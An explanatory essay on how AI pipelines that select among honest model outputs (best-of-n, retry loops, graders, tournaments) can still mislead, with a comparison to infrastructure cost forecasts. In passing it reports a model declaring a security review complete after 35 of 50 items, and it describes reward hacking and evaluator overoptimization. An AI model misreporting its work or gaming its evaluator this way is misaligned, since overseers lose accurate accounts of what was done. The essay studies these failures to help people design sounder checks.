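# Can an AI pipeline mislead by selecting among honest outputs?

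## What is an AI pipeline that selects among outputs, and what is an innocent output?

An AI pipeline is a program that calls a language model several times and combines, checks or selects the outputs before delivering a result. A language model seldom gives the same answer twice, so developers can generate several answers to one request, score them, and show the user only those that score well. This usually improves the result, but the selected answers can give the user a false impression even when each one is honest.

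Suppose a manager asks such a system for a progress report on a software release due in three weeks. Eleven of the fifteen planned features work. The system passes the project's notes and test logs to a language model ten times and gets ten drafts, none written to mislead. Eight drafts give the full count and warn that the release will probably slip. One describes the eleven working features accurately and at length but doesn't mention the other four. One counts a broken payment module as working because the model misread a test log. A second model then scores the drafts on a rubric that gives points for clear evidence of progress. The draft about the eleven working features scores highest, so the system sends it to the manager and discards the other nine. The manager, unaware of the other drafts, tells a customer that the release is on schedule.

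Every sentence the manager read was true. If the system had sent one of the ten drafts at random, the manager would have had an eight in ten chance of reading the warning.

A model call is one request to a language model and the output it returns, so the manager's report took ten calls to write and more to score. A candidate is an output that the pipeline may deliver or discard. The evaluator is whatever scores or approves candidates. In the manager's case it was a second model with a rubric, but it can also be a suite of software tests, a person, or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study from Yale and IBM, describes a few forms of language-model evaluator. A scalar judge gives each candidate a number, a pairwise judge names the better of two, and a ranking judge picks the best from a whole set.

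The evaluator may be a small part of the program, but it matters more than that suggests. An engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a project in which many copies of Claude wrote a compiler. It advises developers to make the automatic check nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

### Four ways of choosing

The simplest operation is filtering by a threshold. If s(y) is the score of candidate y and t is the cut-off, the pipeline delivers every y for which s(y) ≥ t, which may be all of the candidates or none. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes a research command that filters individual claims this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command searches the web from several angles, cross-checks the sources and writes one report that leaves out the claims that failed the check. Claims that the checkers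 could not test, for instance because of a technical error, appear in the report as unverified. Users can still read what each agent found by opening the progress view, but someone who receives only the report cannot.

Ranking, or best-of-n, means producing n candidates and delivering the one with the highest score. Unlike a filter, it always delivers something, even if every candidate is poor. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at each question and kept the one in which the model reported the highest confidence, with no outside check. The benchmark score rose from 41.6% to 44.4%.

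Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has shipped best-of-n in two forms. In version 2.2 (December 2025), several agents attempted the same task, and a judging agent picked a winner and explained why. In version 3 (April 2026), a parent agent comments on the different results, and the user picks one or asks for several to be merged. According to *Worktrees*, Cursor's current documentation, each model works in its own copy of the code, so nothing reaches the main project until the user chooses. Letting the user choose matters because a programmer who picks the winner has seen the losing candidates and knows how far they disagreed, unlike the manager with the progress report.

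A retry loop generates candidates until the evaluator accepts one. The pipeline delivers that candidate and stops, so there are no later candidates to compare it with. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Watts and Sokol, formalizes this process. One model generates an output, n checkers vote on it, and if fewer than k approve, the model starts again from scratch. Watts and Sokol tested this on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, could nearly always solve until a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. Under that pressure, the model ended up wrong in 62 of 100 runs. With six checkers and a threshold of four, the loop needed 2,405 attempts to collect 1,000 approved answers. Of those, 15.6% were wrong, a reduction in error of three quarters, even though a single check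 approved about 21% of the bad answers and 73% of the good ones.

Commercial retry loops tend to add feedback. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which the user writes a rubric, a separate grader scores the work against it, and the agent revises until the work passes or the attempts run out (three by default, twenty at most). The agent receives the grader's explanation of what failed, so each new candidate starts out closer to the rubric than the last.

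Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the same service, apply the loop to a one-page brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The grader was the same model as the writer but had no access to the writer's reasoning. It rejected the first draft for giving no figure for demand charges (fees for a site's peak power use) and for citing a news article for a company's net loss where the rubric required an official filing. The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website that turned out to be a press release, and the grader rejected that too. It passed the third draft about thirteen minutes after the start. The grader was this strict because of the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat warn that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything", and that a lenient grader ends the loop with the bad version still in place.

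Most serious systems chain several of these stages. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists patterns that Claude can combine in one program, including generating many ideas and filtering them, running a tournament in which a judging agent compares attempts in pairs, and looping until a stop condition is met. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, is built entirely as a chain of stages. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* describes one agent that drafts hypotheses from the literature, another that reviews them, a third that ranks them in a tournament, and a fourth that refines the top-ranked. The tournament uses Elo ratings, the chess system that computes a player's strength from wins and losses. Google DeepMind (2026) has previewed a version for companies with Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories.

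In a chain of evaluators, each one works only with what the previous stage let through, so even a careful final judge cannot weigh evidence that an earlier filter wrongly discarded. If the manager's company had a second model summarise the winning reports from twenty projects, that model could check every sentence of its summary against those reports and find nothing wrong, without ever seeing the reports that were rejected.

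The progress report example is invented but plausible. Anthropic suggests using these programs to compile a status report from a company's Slack messages. It does not suggest scoring the drafts for good news, and a sensible developer would not do so on purpose. But a rubric can unintentionally favor good news, for example if it gives points for concrete achievements and none for open problems.

### Innocent outputs

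An innocent output is one that a model call produces without aiming to mislead. People disagree about whether language models have aims, but the definition applies either way, because a model without aims would produce only innocent outputs.

The manager's ten drafts include all three kinds. The eight that give the full count and the warning are true. The one that misreads the test log is honestly mistaken, because its false statement comes from an ordinary reading error. The one that describes eleven features and omits four is true but partial.

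Partial outputs are the hardest to catch, because a fact-checker can confirm them line by line. In the first draft of the charging brief, for example, all six citations led to live pages, and all six quotations matched their sources and supported the claims beside them. But the draft lacked a number the reader needed, and the grader noticed only because the rubric had a checklist of required topics as well as a citation check. One item on the checklist required at least one source arguing that the economics of charging are unfavourable, to balance the good news.

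Some outputs are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes stops early on long tasks and declares the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. A list of 35 findings with no claim about the rest is true but partial. If Claude writes that the review is complete, the output is false, and whether it is innocent depends on why Claude wrote that, which may not be clear from the text alone.

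Feedback causes a different problem, because some of the slant can then come from the writing as well as the selection. In the manager's case, only the evaluator had the rubric. If a grader had instead told the writer that its draft failed for showing too little progress, the next draft would have been written under an instruction to show more. A clean test of selection therefore needs a pipeline in which the writers get no information about the scoring rule.

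### Three claims about such pipelines

People who worry about selection may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

The mildest objection to selecting is that the delivered output is sometimes wrong. OpenAI's best-of-eight procedure still gave wrong answers to more than half of the exam questions. *Time to REFLECT* tested judges by planting a single fault in a research agent's work and checking whether a judge scored the sound version higher than the faulty one. The best judge did so for 47.5% of final reports and 54.5% of cases of faulty tool use, with ties counted as failures. Faulty candidates will therefore often get past such judges. But a pipeline can deliver errors and still beat a single model call, as it did for OpenAI and for Watts and Sokol, so errors alone are a weak reason to object to selecting.

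A more serious claim is that, over many deliveries, the delivered output errs systematically in the direction the evaluator rewards. If the manager's pipeline merely made mistakes, some weekly reports would be too gloomy and others too cheerful, and over a year the manager would end up with roughly the right idea. With a rubric that gives points for progress, the mistakes mostly make the reports too cheerful. A system-level misleading result is a delivered output that leaves its reader with beliefs that err systematically in this way. Researchers cannot detect this from an accuracy score, since 44.4% correct is compatible with both lopsided and balanced errors. They have to compare delivered outputs with the truth and record the direction of each error.

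Watts and Sokol's results hint that the concern is real. They noticed that some bad outputs win approval more often than others, and so make up a larger share of the errors delivered than of the errors generated. In their second experiment, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret. An estimate that treated all bad outputs as equally likely to pass predicted a failure rate of 2.2%, but the measured rate was 3.2%. Selection still made errors much rarer, since the rate without checkers was roughly 22%. The strength of this effect depends on how noisy the scores are and how many candidates compete.

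The last claim is that the system deceives its reader. Counting errors cannot establish this alone, because the claim also depends on how "deceive" is defined. If deception requires somebody who intends to mislead, ten innocent calls and a carelessly worded rubric do not meet that condition. Some definitions drop the intent condition and require only that the misleading happens because of what it achieves. Someone can therefore consistently accept that the manager's reports lean toward good news week after week and deny that anything in the pipeline deceived the manager.

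## How can choosing among honest outputs give a false result?

Suppose a company has sixteen proposals for cutting costs. A pipeline makes one model call per proposal to estimate its yearly saving, then delivers the proposal with the highest estimate. The true savings average $1 million, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $100,000. The estimates are honest but imperfect. Each differs from the true saving by a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of $100,000. On average, the selected proposal will have an estimated saving of about $1.25 million but a true saving of about $1.125 million.

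Each model call gave an honest estimate, and if the company tried all sixteen proposals, it would find the estimates right on average. But it adopts only the winner, whose estimate is on average $125,000 too high. The pipeline still chose well, because a proposal picked at random would have saved only $1 million.

### Why the winner is overrated

Let q be a candidate's true quality and e the evaluator's error, so that the score is s = q + e. Across all candidates, e averages zero. A candidate can score high because q is high, because e happens to be high, or both. The pipeline selects on s alone, so picking the highest s favours candidates with high e as well as high q.

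We can estimate how much of the winning score is luck by assuming that q and e are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because q and e are then interchangeable, we can't tell from their sum which contributed more, so the best guess is that each contributed half.

The winner's expected score depends on the standard deviation of s, which is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's expected score is therefore about 1.41κ, and half of that is overstatement.

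| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Its true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

As n grows, the delivered output gets better, but its score overstates its quality by more. Both effects grow slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound, κ ≤ √(2 ln n). Doubling the overstatement from its level at 16 candidates would take roughly 3,000 candidates.

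Decision analysts knew this effect long before language models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who ranks options by unbiased estimates and takes the top one should expect disappointment. With three options of equal true value and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one, the expected disappointment is 0.85, and the winner ranks first only by luck. The curse weakens as the options' true values move apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported (Smith and Winkler, 2007, a correction). At three standard deviations it nearly vanishes, because the best option wins 98% of the time. Drafts that one model writes in reply to one request will often be close in quality, which is when the curse is strong.

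In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give a general formula for the expected overstatement, (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the table, h² is one half. With 16 candidates, an evaluator with h² of 0.9 would cut the overstatement from 1.25 to 0.19 and raise the gain in quality from 1.25 to 1.68. The formula leaves out any error that all the candidates share. If an evaluator gives every draft two points too many, the winner's score includes those two points, but selection didn't add them.

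Hu and Tang tested their model on small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test questions. They measured the true gain on 600 held-out questions. For the first round, their model predicted that a 16-question test set would overstate the gains of accepted rewrites by 9.0 percentage points, and the observed figure was 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and the observed figure was 3.2. The predictions were close only on average. On one task, the gain was overstated by 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0.

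The effect can occur with only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that makes things worse by one unit, measured with a normal error whose standard deviation is also one unit. The pipeline accepts the change only if it looks like an improvement, which requires an error of more than one unit and happens about 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is 1.53 units, so an accepted change appears to help by about half a unit on average, although it actually does one unit of harm.

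### Retrying until something passes

A retry loop works this way too. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of request correctly in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 30%. (The single checker in Watts and Sokol's maths experiment was of roughly this standard.)

After one attempt, the pipeline has accepted a right answer for 18% of requests (0.2 × 0.9) and a wrong answer for 24% (0.8 × 0.3). It has accepted no answer for the other 58%, and can honestly report to the user that it failed. Each further attempt splits the remaining requests in the same proportions.

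| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 57% | 0% |

Accepted answers are wrong 57% of the time in every row, so retrying does not make them less reliable here. It replaces honest failures with answers, and more of those are wrong than right. Someone who looks at the completion rate would see it rise from 42% to 100% and might conclude that the system had become very good at the job.

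*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the ceiling shown in the last row. Retrying cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 43% here. A model that was right half the time on its first attempt would be more accurate than this loop, however many retries the loop allowed.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes retrying worse. Suppose that half of the requests are easy, with 80% of attempts right, and half are impossible. With the same evaluator, a third of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. With unlimited retries, the share rises to 54%, because most easy requests are soon answered correctly, while impossible ones are retried until the evaluator accepts a wrong answer. Per hundred requests, the second attempt alone adds about eight right answers and eleven wrong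 ones, so it does more harm than good if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

Stroebl and colleagues tested models that are now old on programming tasks, and found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. The rise was steep for some models and gentle for others, and they could not explain why. When they counted a wrong program as four times as bad as a right one was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing cost nothing.

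The loop distorts results most when the model admits failure. Suppose a request is impossible and the model outputs "I could not do this" in 90% of attempts. In the other 10%, it makes an honest mistake and presents a wrong answer as right. The evaluator checks for a finished answer, so it always rejects the admission, and it accepts 30% of the wrong answers. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of ending the loop with a wrong answer. The user receives a wrong answer about 9% of the time if three attempts are allowed, 46% with twenty, and 95% with a hundred.

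The model was candid 90% of the time, and this didn't affect what the evaluator accepted. The pipeline can still report a failure when the attempts run out, though this rarely happens if many attempts are allowed. A developer could fix the problem by letting the evaluator accept a well-supported admission of failure as a valid result, but many evaluators can't do that. A software test suite, for example, checks whether code runs correctly, so a note explaining why the code can't be written fails every test.

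### True statements, false summary

These loops deliver a false answer. A pipeline can also mislead using only true statements, as the manager's progress report on the software release did.

Suppose a company has twenty such projects, each with eleven working features and four broken ones. For each project, a model writes ten short notes, each accurately describing three features chosen at random. The evaluator gives a note one point for every working feature it describes. A single note has a 36% chance of describing three working features. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten notes does so, and the pipeline then selects such a note.

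Another model then summarises the twenty winning notes for the head office. In about four weeks out of five, all sixty features in the notes will work, and the summary can accurately report this, even though 80 of the 300 features across the company are broken. If the pipeline had picked the notes at random, about 16 of the sixty features would have been broken, and the head office would have had a fair picture from the same amount of text.

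Readers of the summary falsely infer that the sixty examples are roughly typical, unless someone tells them otherwise. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public statements, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context warrant, even if its individual statements are true. The scheme lists selective presentation as one of the mechanisms.

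People also do this deliberately. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models slant true facts towards a goal, draws on psychological research into "paltering", the strategic use of true statements to create a misleading impression. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who shares selected research findings with policy makers, as the tobacco industry did. The propagandist doesn't have to fake anything, because the results of honest studies vary by chance and some will support the propagandist's position. In the twenty-project company, a scoring rule makes the selection, so the false result can arise without anyone wanting it.

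### How far selection can go

Selection cannot deliver an output that the model never produces, and one round of best-of-n can make a given kind of output at most n times as likely. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) states this limit for any rule that picks one of n independent candidates. Suppose a single call produces a certain kind of output with probability p. The pipeline can deliver that kind only if at least one candidate is of that kind, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is never more than np.

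If a model invents a test result once in 10,000 calls, a best-of-ten pipeline will deliver an invented result at most about once in 1,000 deliveries. This limit is reassuring for rare faults, but much less so for common ones. Suppose the model that writes the manager's weekly report leaves out the warning about the release in 20% of drafts, as two of the ten did. If the evaluator picks a draft without the warning whenever there is one, the manager's report will lack the warning in 89% of weeks (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though 80% of drafts include it.

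Selection can suppress some outputs more strongly than it amplifies others. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities under best-of-n. When a model has many possible outputs and none is common, best-of-ten makes the top-scoring ones about ten times as likely and those with middling scores about fifty times less likely. A routine caveat that lowers the score by a few points can therefore nearly disappear from the delivered outputs, even though the model often writes it.

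A retry loop has a similar limit, which depends on how often the evaluator accepts a candidate. The loop in the earlier table accepts 42% of attempts, so even with unlimited retries it can make a kind of output at most about 2.4 times as likely (1/0.42). A loop that accepts one candidate in a thousand can make some outputs a thousand times as likely. A strict evaluator is therefore safer than a lenient one only if it uses the right criteria.

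Repeated rounds of selection multiply the limit. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, relies on the fact that choosing the best of n outputs, each already the best of n, is the same as choosing the best of n². After m rounds, the result is equivalent to choosing the best of n to the power m. Ten rounds of choosing the better of two therefore amount to best-of-1,024, and at that level a kind of output that the model produces once in a thousand calls could appear in 64% of deliveries. The rounds compound only if each one draws on the winners of the last, as in a knockout tournament or when developers train a model on the selected outputs, and not if the same best-of-two pipeline runs on ten separate requests.

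No fixed limit applies to rounds with feedback, such as the rubric loop in Anthropic's service. The evaluator's comments change what the model writes next, so an output that was very unlikely in the first draft may be likely in the third.

Repeated rounds can also accumulate error. If a system considers a hundred changes in turn, each doing one unit of harm as in the earlier example, and tests each against the current version with fresh questions, it will accept about sixteen. The gains it logs will total about 8 units, while its true performance falls by about 16. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this, in which every accepted change has a measured gain while true performance steadily falls.

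The proof assumes that every proposal is harmful and that each round has new test questions. Most systems reuse the same questions, which may slow the decline, because a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat. Hu and Tang saw such declines in their exploratory runs but not in their larger, preregistered study. Scores were still inflated throughout that study. With 16 reused questions, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points.

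### Random error and consistent taste

So far the evaluator's error has mostly been random. Random error makes the winner's score too high, which misleads a reader who sees the score or a claim that depends on it, such as the promised saving of $1.25 million. But random error doesn't push the text in any particular direction, so if a noisy evaluator picks the best of sixteen poems and the reader sees only the poem, the reader gets a better poem and no false belief.

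Suppose instead that the evaluator consistently likes cheerful reports, and that cheerfulness has nothing to do with quality. The score is now s = q + c + e, where c is how cheerful the draft is, and all three parts are independent with standard deviation 1. With sixteen candidates, the winner is on average 1.02 standard deviations above a typical draft in both quality and cheerfulness. The slant is in the text, so it can mislead a reader who never sees a score.

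Averaging the scores of several judges reduces their random error but not a preference they share. Suppose four judges with independent random errors score every draft, and all four favour cheerful reports. The winner of sixteen drafts is then 1.18 standard deviations more cheerful than a typical draft, up from 1.02 with one judge. The increase occurs because random error weakens the effect of both cheerfulness and quality on the choice, and averaging reduces that error. Four copies of one model are likely to share preferences, so a panel of them could make the slant slightly worse while making the scores look more dependable.

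*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described how a reward model could come to favor long answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

People often group these problems under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four versions of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

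In the regressional version, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. This is the winner's overstatement, which Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid. In the extremal version, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme ones that selection finds. In the causal version, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, such as a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything. In the adversarial version, an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

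The adversarial version of Goodhart's law can't come from the writers if their outputs are honest. The causal version requires an intervention, such as giving a writer feedback on what the rubric rewards. The regressional and extremal versions require only selection, so they can arise even when every writer is honest and knows nothing about the scoring.

Precautions that work against random error can fail against the extremal version. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a statistical model that predicts treatment results is accurate on past data and well calibrated, and the analysts test it on cases that were not used to build it. Yet the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing, despite its predicted benefit. That treatment was rare in the past data, so the model could be badly wrong about it and still be accurate overall.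 An evaluator that agrees with human experts on ordinary drafts could fail in the same way on the unusual drafts that get the highest scores.

### When a few scores are wildly wrong

The table of overstatements is based on normally distributed errors, which are almost never huge. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge values are rare but not negligible. For example, a grader may misparse one draft in a hundred and give it an absurd score.

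Suppose an evaluator measures quality perfectly except in 1% of candidates, where a fault produces an enormous random score unrelated to quality. A random candidate has an expected quality of zero. With 20 candidates, the winner's expected quality is about 1.5, because the fault usually doesn't occur. With 100 candidates, it falls to about 0.9, because there is a 63% chance of at least one faulty score, and a faulty score always beats the accurate ones. With 500 candidates, the winner almost certainly has a faulty score, and the pipeline does hardly better than picking at random, even though the winning score has kept rising.

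Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, expected quality eventually returns to its starting level as the required score rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. An extreme score under heavy-tailed error most likely comes from one extreme error, whereas under normally distributed error it usually requires both good quality and an error that happens to raise the score.

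*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can be before a measure stops tracking the goal among the selected cases. The limit depends heavily on how the measure's errors are distributed. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors are normal, the paper's rough formula allows selection down to about the top one in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the limit is the top 14% at the same correlation and the top 49%, roughly best-of-two, at a correlation of 0.9. A high correlation between an evaluator and human judgement is therefore weak assurance unless someone has also looked at the evaluator's worst errors.

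It isn't clear which kind of error current evaluators make. Kwa and colleagues examined two older reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But their reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they thought the errors probably weren't. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the worrying pattern in its best-of-n experiments, where the score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while true quality rose at first and then collapsed.

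### Selecting on confidence

Confidence is a natural thing to select on, but doing so can give a false result even without random error. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time. It states a confidence between 40% and 80%, with every value equally likely and unrelated to whether that particular answer is right. Its average stated confidence is therefore 60%, which matches its accuracy. If a pipeline generates four answers and delivers the most confident one, the delivered answer's stated confidence will average 72%. With sixteen answers, that average rises to about 78%, but the delivered answer is still right 60% of the time.

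Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. Their proof covers systems that act without human approval when their stated confidence passes a threshold, on tasks where the true chance of success is below that threshold. Among the delivered outputs that pass, best-of-n widens the gap between stated confidence and true success as n grows, until it approaches the gap at the highest confidence the model ever states. This happens even with what they call a noiseless verifier.

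In the theorem, "noiseless" means that the evaluator's score rises strictly with stated confidence. The score has no random error, but it always favors the more confident answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Selecting on confidence can still raise accuracy if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, as in OpenAI's best-of-eight procedure. But the exam score doesn't show whether the chosen answers had a stated confidence of 45% or 95%, and a user who relies on the stated confidence needs to know that.

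Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 100 questions with known answers. They first asked the model to state its confidence, but it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers, so they instead calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25.

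A single unselected answer had a Brier score of about 0.55, where lower is better. Choosing among 32 candidates reduced the score to about 0.27 when the selector had access to the right answers and rewarded only calibration. Adding a large bonus for passing the confidence threshold made the score about 41% worse than that, though still better than with no selection. Few pipelines have access to the right answers. A selector that lacked them and rewarded extreme confidence chose answers with an average confidence of 96% and a Brier score of 0.60, slightly worse than with no selection. Choosing at random among the same candidates produced none of the inflation that the threshold bonus caused.

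## Have organisations been misled by selection among honest reports?

Governments face a version of the sixteen-proposal problem when they decide which roads and railways to build. They receive more proposals than they can afford, each with an estimate of its costs and benefits, and they tend to fund the ones that look best. The finished projects usually cost more than estimated. Researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether these overruns show that planners lie.

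### The dispute over infrastructure forecasts

The best-known argument that lying explains errors in project forecasts is Bent Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009). Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In a second set of 208 projects, new rail lines carried an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast. The Channel Tunnel's promoters told investors that a 10% allowance for unforeseen construction costs was reasonable, but construction went 80% over budget and revenues were half the forecast.

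Flyvbjerg attributes the errors to strategic misrepresentation, his term for promoters understating costs and overstating benefits to win funding. He reaches this explanation by elimination. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of zero, but these errors fall mostly on one side. Honest forecasters should also improve with practice, but cost estimates did not improve over the 70 years he studied. Unconscious optimism could make the errors one-sided, but he doubts that a whole profession could stay too optimistic for 70 years without noticing.

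He also cites interviews about large British transport projects. A local planner admitted that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians, who are aware that a high cost makes national funding less likely. Another interviewee described project approval as a test to pass, so everyone presents the project at its best.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, accept that such things happen but reject the argument from one-sided errors. In their model, forecasts are right on average across all proposals. A government builds a project if its forecast payoff plus some random influence, such as local politics, exceeds a threshold. They prove that the forecasts for the projects it builds are too high on average, for the same reason that the winner among the sixteen cost-cutting proposals was overrated.

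The forecast only has to influence the decision a little. This matters because studies disagree about how much governments heed cost-benefit analysis. Eliasson and Fosgerau think estimated costs, at least, almost always count, since money is scarce. They add that a project with no obvious rivals has usually survived some earlier screening. A traffic forecast for a large project can cost several hundred thousand euros, so nobody commissions one for a project picked at random.

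A government tired of overruns might demand a higher ratio of benefits to costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this enlarges the bias, because a project of any given true worth then needs a more favourable forecasting error to pass. The higher requirement also raises the true quality of the average project built, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts. As with best-of-n, the chosen projects become both better and more overrated. Flyvbjerg's title is therefore half right. The projects that look best on paper do tend to have the most flattering errors, even when every forecaster is honest, but they aren't necessarily the worst projects.

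To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%.

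Competition among proposals also affects overruns. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list until it had 4,610 proposals and picked one in ten, errors of 40% led to cost overruns of almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 empirical studies range from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. Even with large errors, the chosen projects had a much higher true benefit-cost ratio than a random selection.

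The simulation shows only what could happen, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume how noisy the forecasts were. Selection also explains some of Flyvbjerg's figures better than others. The rail forecasts he studied overstated passenger numbers by an average of 106%, over three times the largest benefit error mentioned above. The roads he studied carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast, which neither selection nor lying would explain.

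Eliasson and Fosgerau derive a prediction that researchers can test on completed projects alone. If forecasts equal the true payoff plus independent noise, the overstatement among chosen projects should be largest for those with the lowest true payoffs, because they needed the most favourable noise to be chosen. Lying could produce the same pattern, since the promoters of a weak project have the most to hide. Eliasson and Fosgerau claim only that "we can refute the argument of Flyvbjerg, we cannot refute his conclusion."

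Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, concede the main point of this proof without mentioning it. They analyse 2,062 public projects, with an average cost overrun of about 40%. They note that if governments carry out only the projects that look good on paper, the record will lean towards underestimated costs and overestimated benefits, "even if the estimations themselves are honest and balanced." They say this bias is difficult, and sometimes impossible, to correct for statistically.

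Even so, they treat the one-sided errors as proof of a problem in the forecasters' behaviour, either optimism or misrepresentation. They don't estimate how much of the 40% could come from selection, and without that estimate the conclusion doesn't follow. Flyvbjerg's position has shifted in another respect. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) attributes bias in small projects mainly to errors of thinking such as optimism, and bias in big, politically important ones mainly to misrepresentation.

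The record of cost overruns may itself result from selection. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that a project often has several cost estimates and several calculations of its actual cost. A manager who supplies data to researchers can pick the pair that shows the smallest overrun. The published overruns will then be smaller than the true ones, even if every figure is genuine.

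### When Swedish costs went up

If selection causes overruns, the estimates that governments used to choose projects should tend to be too low, while estimates made after the real choice should err in both directions. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan to completion, so the two kinds of estimate can be compared.

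The Swedish government effectively chooses a project at the beginning, when the design is vague and nobody has examined the soil. Once in the plan, the project formally needs a separate decision at each stage of further investigation, but the government seldom drops one. A revision of the plan usually removes a few projects at most, and often none.

Between entering the plan and being ready to start, projects became almost 60% more expensive on average. After that, costs rose little. The 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average 4% more than the estimate at the final go-ahead, with a median overrun of 1%. The errors in these late estimates had a standard deviation of 22% across projects, but they mostly cancelled out. Eliasson and Fosgerau's model predicts this for a stage where forecasts are noisy and almost every project passes.

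But selection probably doesn't account for the whole 60%, because the projects change. Planners add features, and managers have little reason to look for savings once a project is safe. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is essential can demand expensive extras. The 60% is also an average of very uneven increases. Costs rose by 20% or less in half of the projects and enormously in a minority.

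Eliasson thinks nobody knows how much optimism adds to this. He also sees no reason for the Swedish Transport Administration to understate the cost of particular projects, since its budget doesn't depend on those estimates. He works there as well as at a university, so he isn't an independent source on that point. Outside promoters do have a reason to understate costs, because a low early estimate can win a project a place that the government will almost never take away. So a procedure that produces overruns from honest estimates can also encourage dishonest ones.

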